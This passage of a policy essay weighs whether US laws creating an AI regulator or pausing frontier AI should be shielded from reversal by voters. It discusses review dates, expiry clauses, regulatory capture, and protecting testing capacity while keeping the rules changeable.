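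Stored records lose value for the same reason, although a record of which companies hid problems in 2028 could still help an inspector in 2033. The main drawback of keeping records is the security risk, because details of how to make a model produce a weapon design would be dangerous if leaked or stolen. Rehiring rights also cost the government almost nothing until people use them, so Congress should find them easier to pass than a protected budget.

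### The case for letting voters undo it

All of these devices make it harder for voters to reverse a policy after they change their minds. One frightening summer can decide an election. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll from November 2026 in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The poll does not show how many of them wanted a pause, let alone how many would want one in 2030.

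A law that creates a regulator in a hurry may also contain errors. The Sanders–Casar bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that could match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Read strictly, that might cover models that companies already sell, which the bill would then ban permanently. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill counts any system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators" as a loss of control, which could describe an ordinary software fault. Congress would want to correct such errors quickly, but a design that slows down the regulator's opponents would also slow down these corrections.

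If the regulator is wrong, delaying AI could harm people. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank that opposes the Sanders–Casar bill, argues that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families. And if the companies it regulates capture it, insulating the regulator from politics will protect an agency that serves those companies. Critics say the Office of Thrift Supervision was captured in this way, and Congress needed to be able to abolish it.

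Supporters can answer that Congress may repeal any act it has passed, so these safeguards mostly prevent a president from undoing the regulator alone. This is a good defence of dated duties and protected funding, but a weaker one of a continuing restriction, because voters choose presidents too. A president who had promised to end the pause could win the election, along with majorities in both chambers, and still lack the 60 Senate votes usually needed to pass a repeal.

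Another answer is that pausing needlessly is a less serious mistake than failing to prevent a catastrophe, because companies can release their models later but nobody can reverse a catastrophe. The argument has force, although delay can also do irreversible harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a treatment. How far it justifies limiting what voters can change depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and voters disagree about that. WLRN reports that Trump has dismissed the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world as a "hoax", and someone who agrees with him has no reason to accept this argument.

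### Review dates, and what to protect

A review date meets part of the objection because it forces Congress to look again. The right date depends on what is being reviewed. The seven years in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would be far too long for a restriction that Congress meant to last two years, but might be reasonable for a testing programme.

What happens if Congress does nothing matters just as much. The federal ban on many semi-automatic "assault weapons" expired in 2004 because the 1994 act that created it had a ten-year limit, even though polls showed that most Americans still supported the ban. When a restriction has an expiry date, its opponents can end it by blocking renewal, whereas supporters of a restriction without one can keep it by blocking repeal.

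Congress could instead keep the restriction in force but guarantee that, on a fixed date, both chambers would decide by simple majority whether to end it. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 already lets the Senate reject recent agency rules without the usual 60 votes. This arrangement would prevent a president from ending the pause by neglect, or a minority of senators from prolonging it when both chambers and the president wanted it to end. A later Senate could change the procedure, but it would have to do so openly.

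The more promising approach is to protect the regulator's capacity but leave its rules open to change. Congress could strongly protect the testing staff, the laboratories, the records and the legal right to inspect models, while letting a new government relax the limits on training or release by an ordinary published decision. Voters who elected an opponent of the pause would get the policy they voted for, and the government would still know what the models could do. If the danger then grew, the government could restore the limits without spending two years hiring.

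The survival of the American testing center suggests that even a government hostile to regulation may keep people who can evaluate models. But the center relies on voluntary agreements and publishes less than it did. A protected testing body would therefore need compulsory access to models and a duty to publish, and companies might fight both.

It also gives up the main advantage of a licensing system. A company that needs no licence has little reason to defend the people who test its models, so the regulator would have to rely on Congress, the security agencies or the public for support. Some entrenchment remains, since permanent experts have their own views and want to keep their work. Congress can still repeal the act or cut the budget. That is probably enough democratic control over a mistaken testing programme, which costs money but does not stop anyone from releasing a model. A mistaken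 ban does far more harm while it lasts, so it needs to be possible to end it sooner and more easily.
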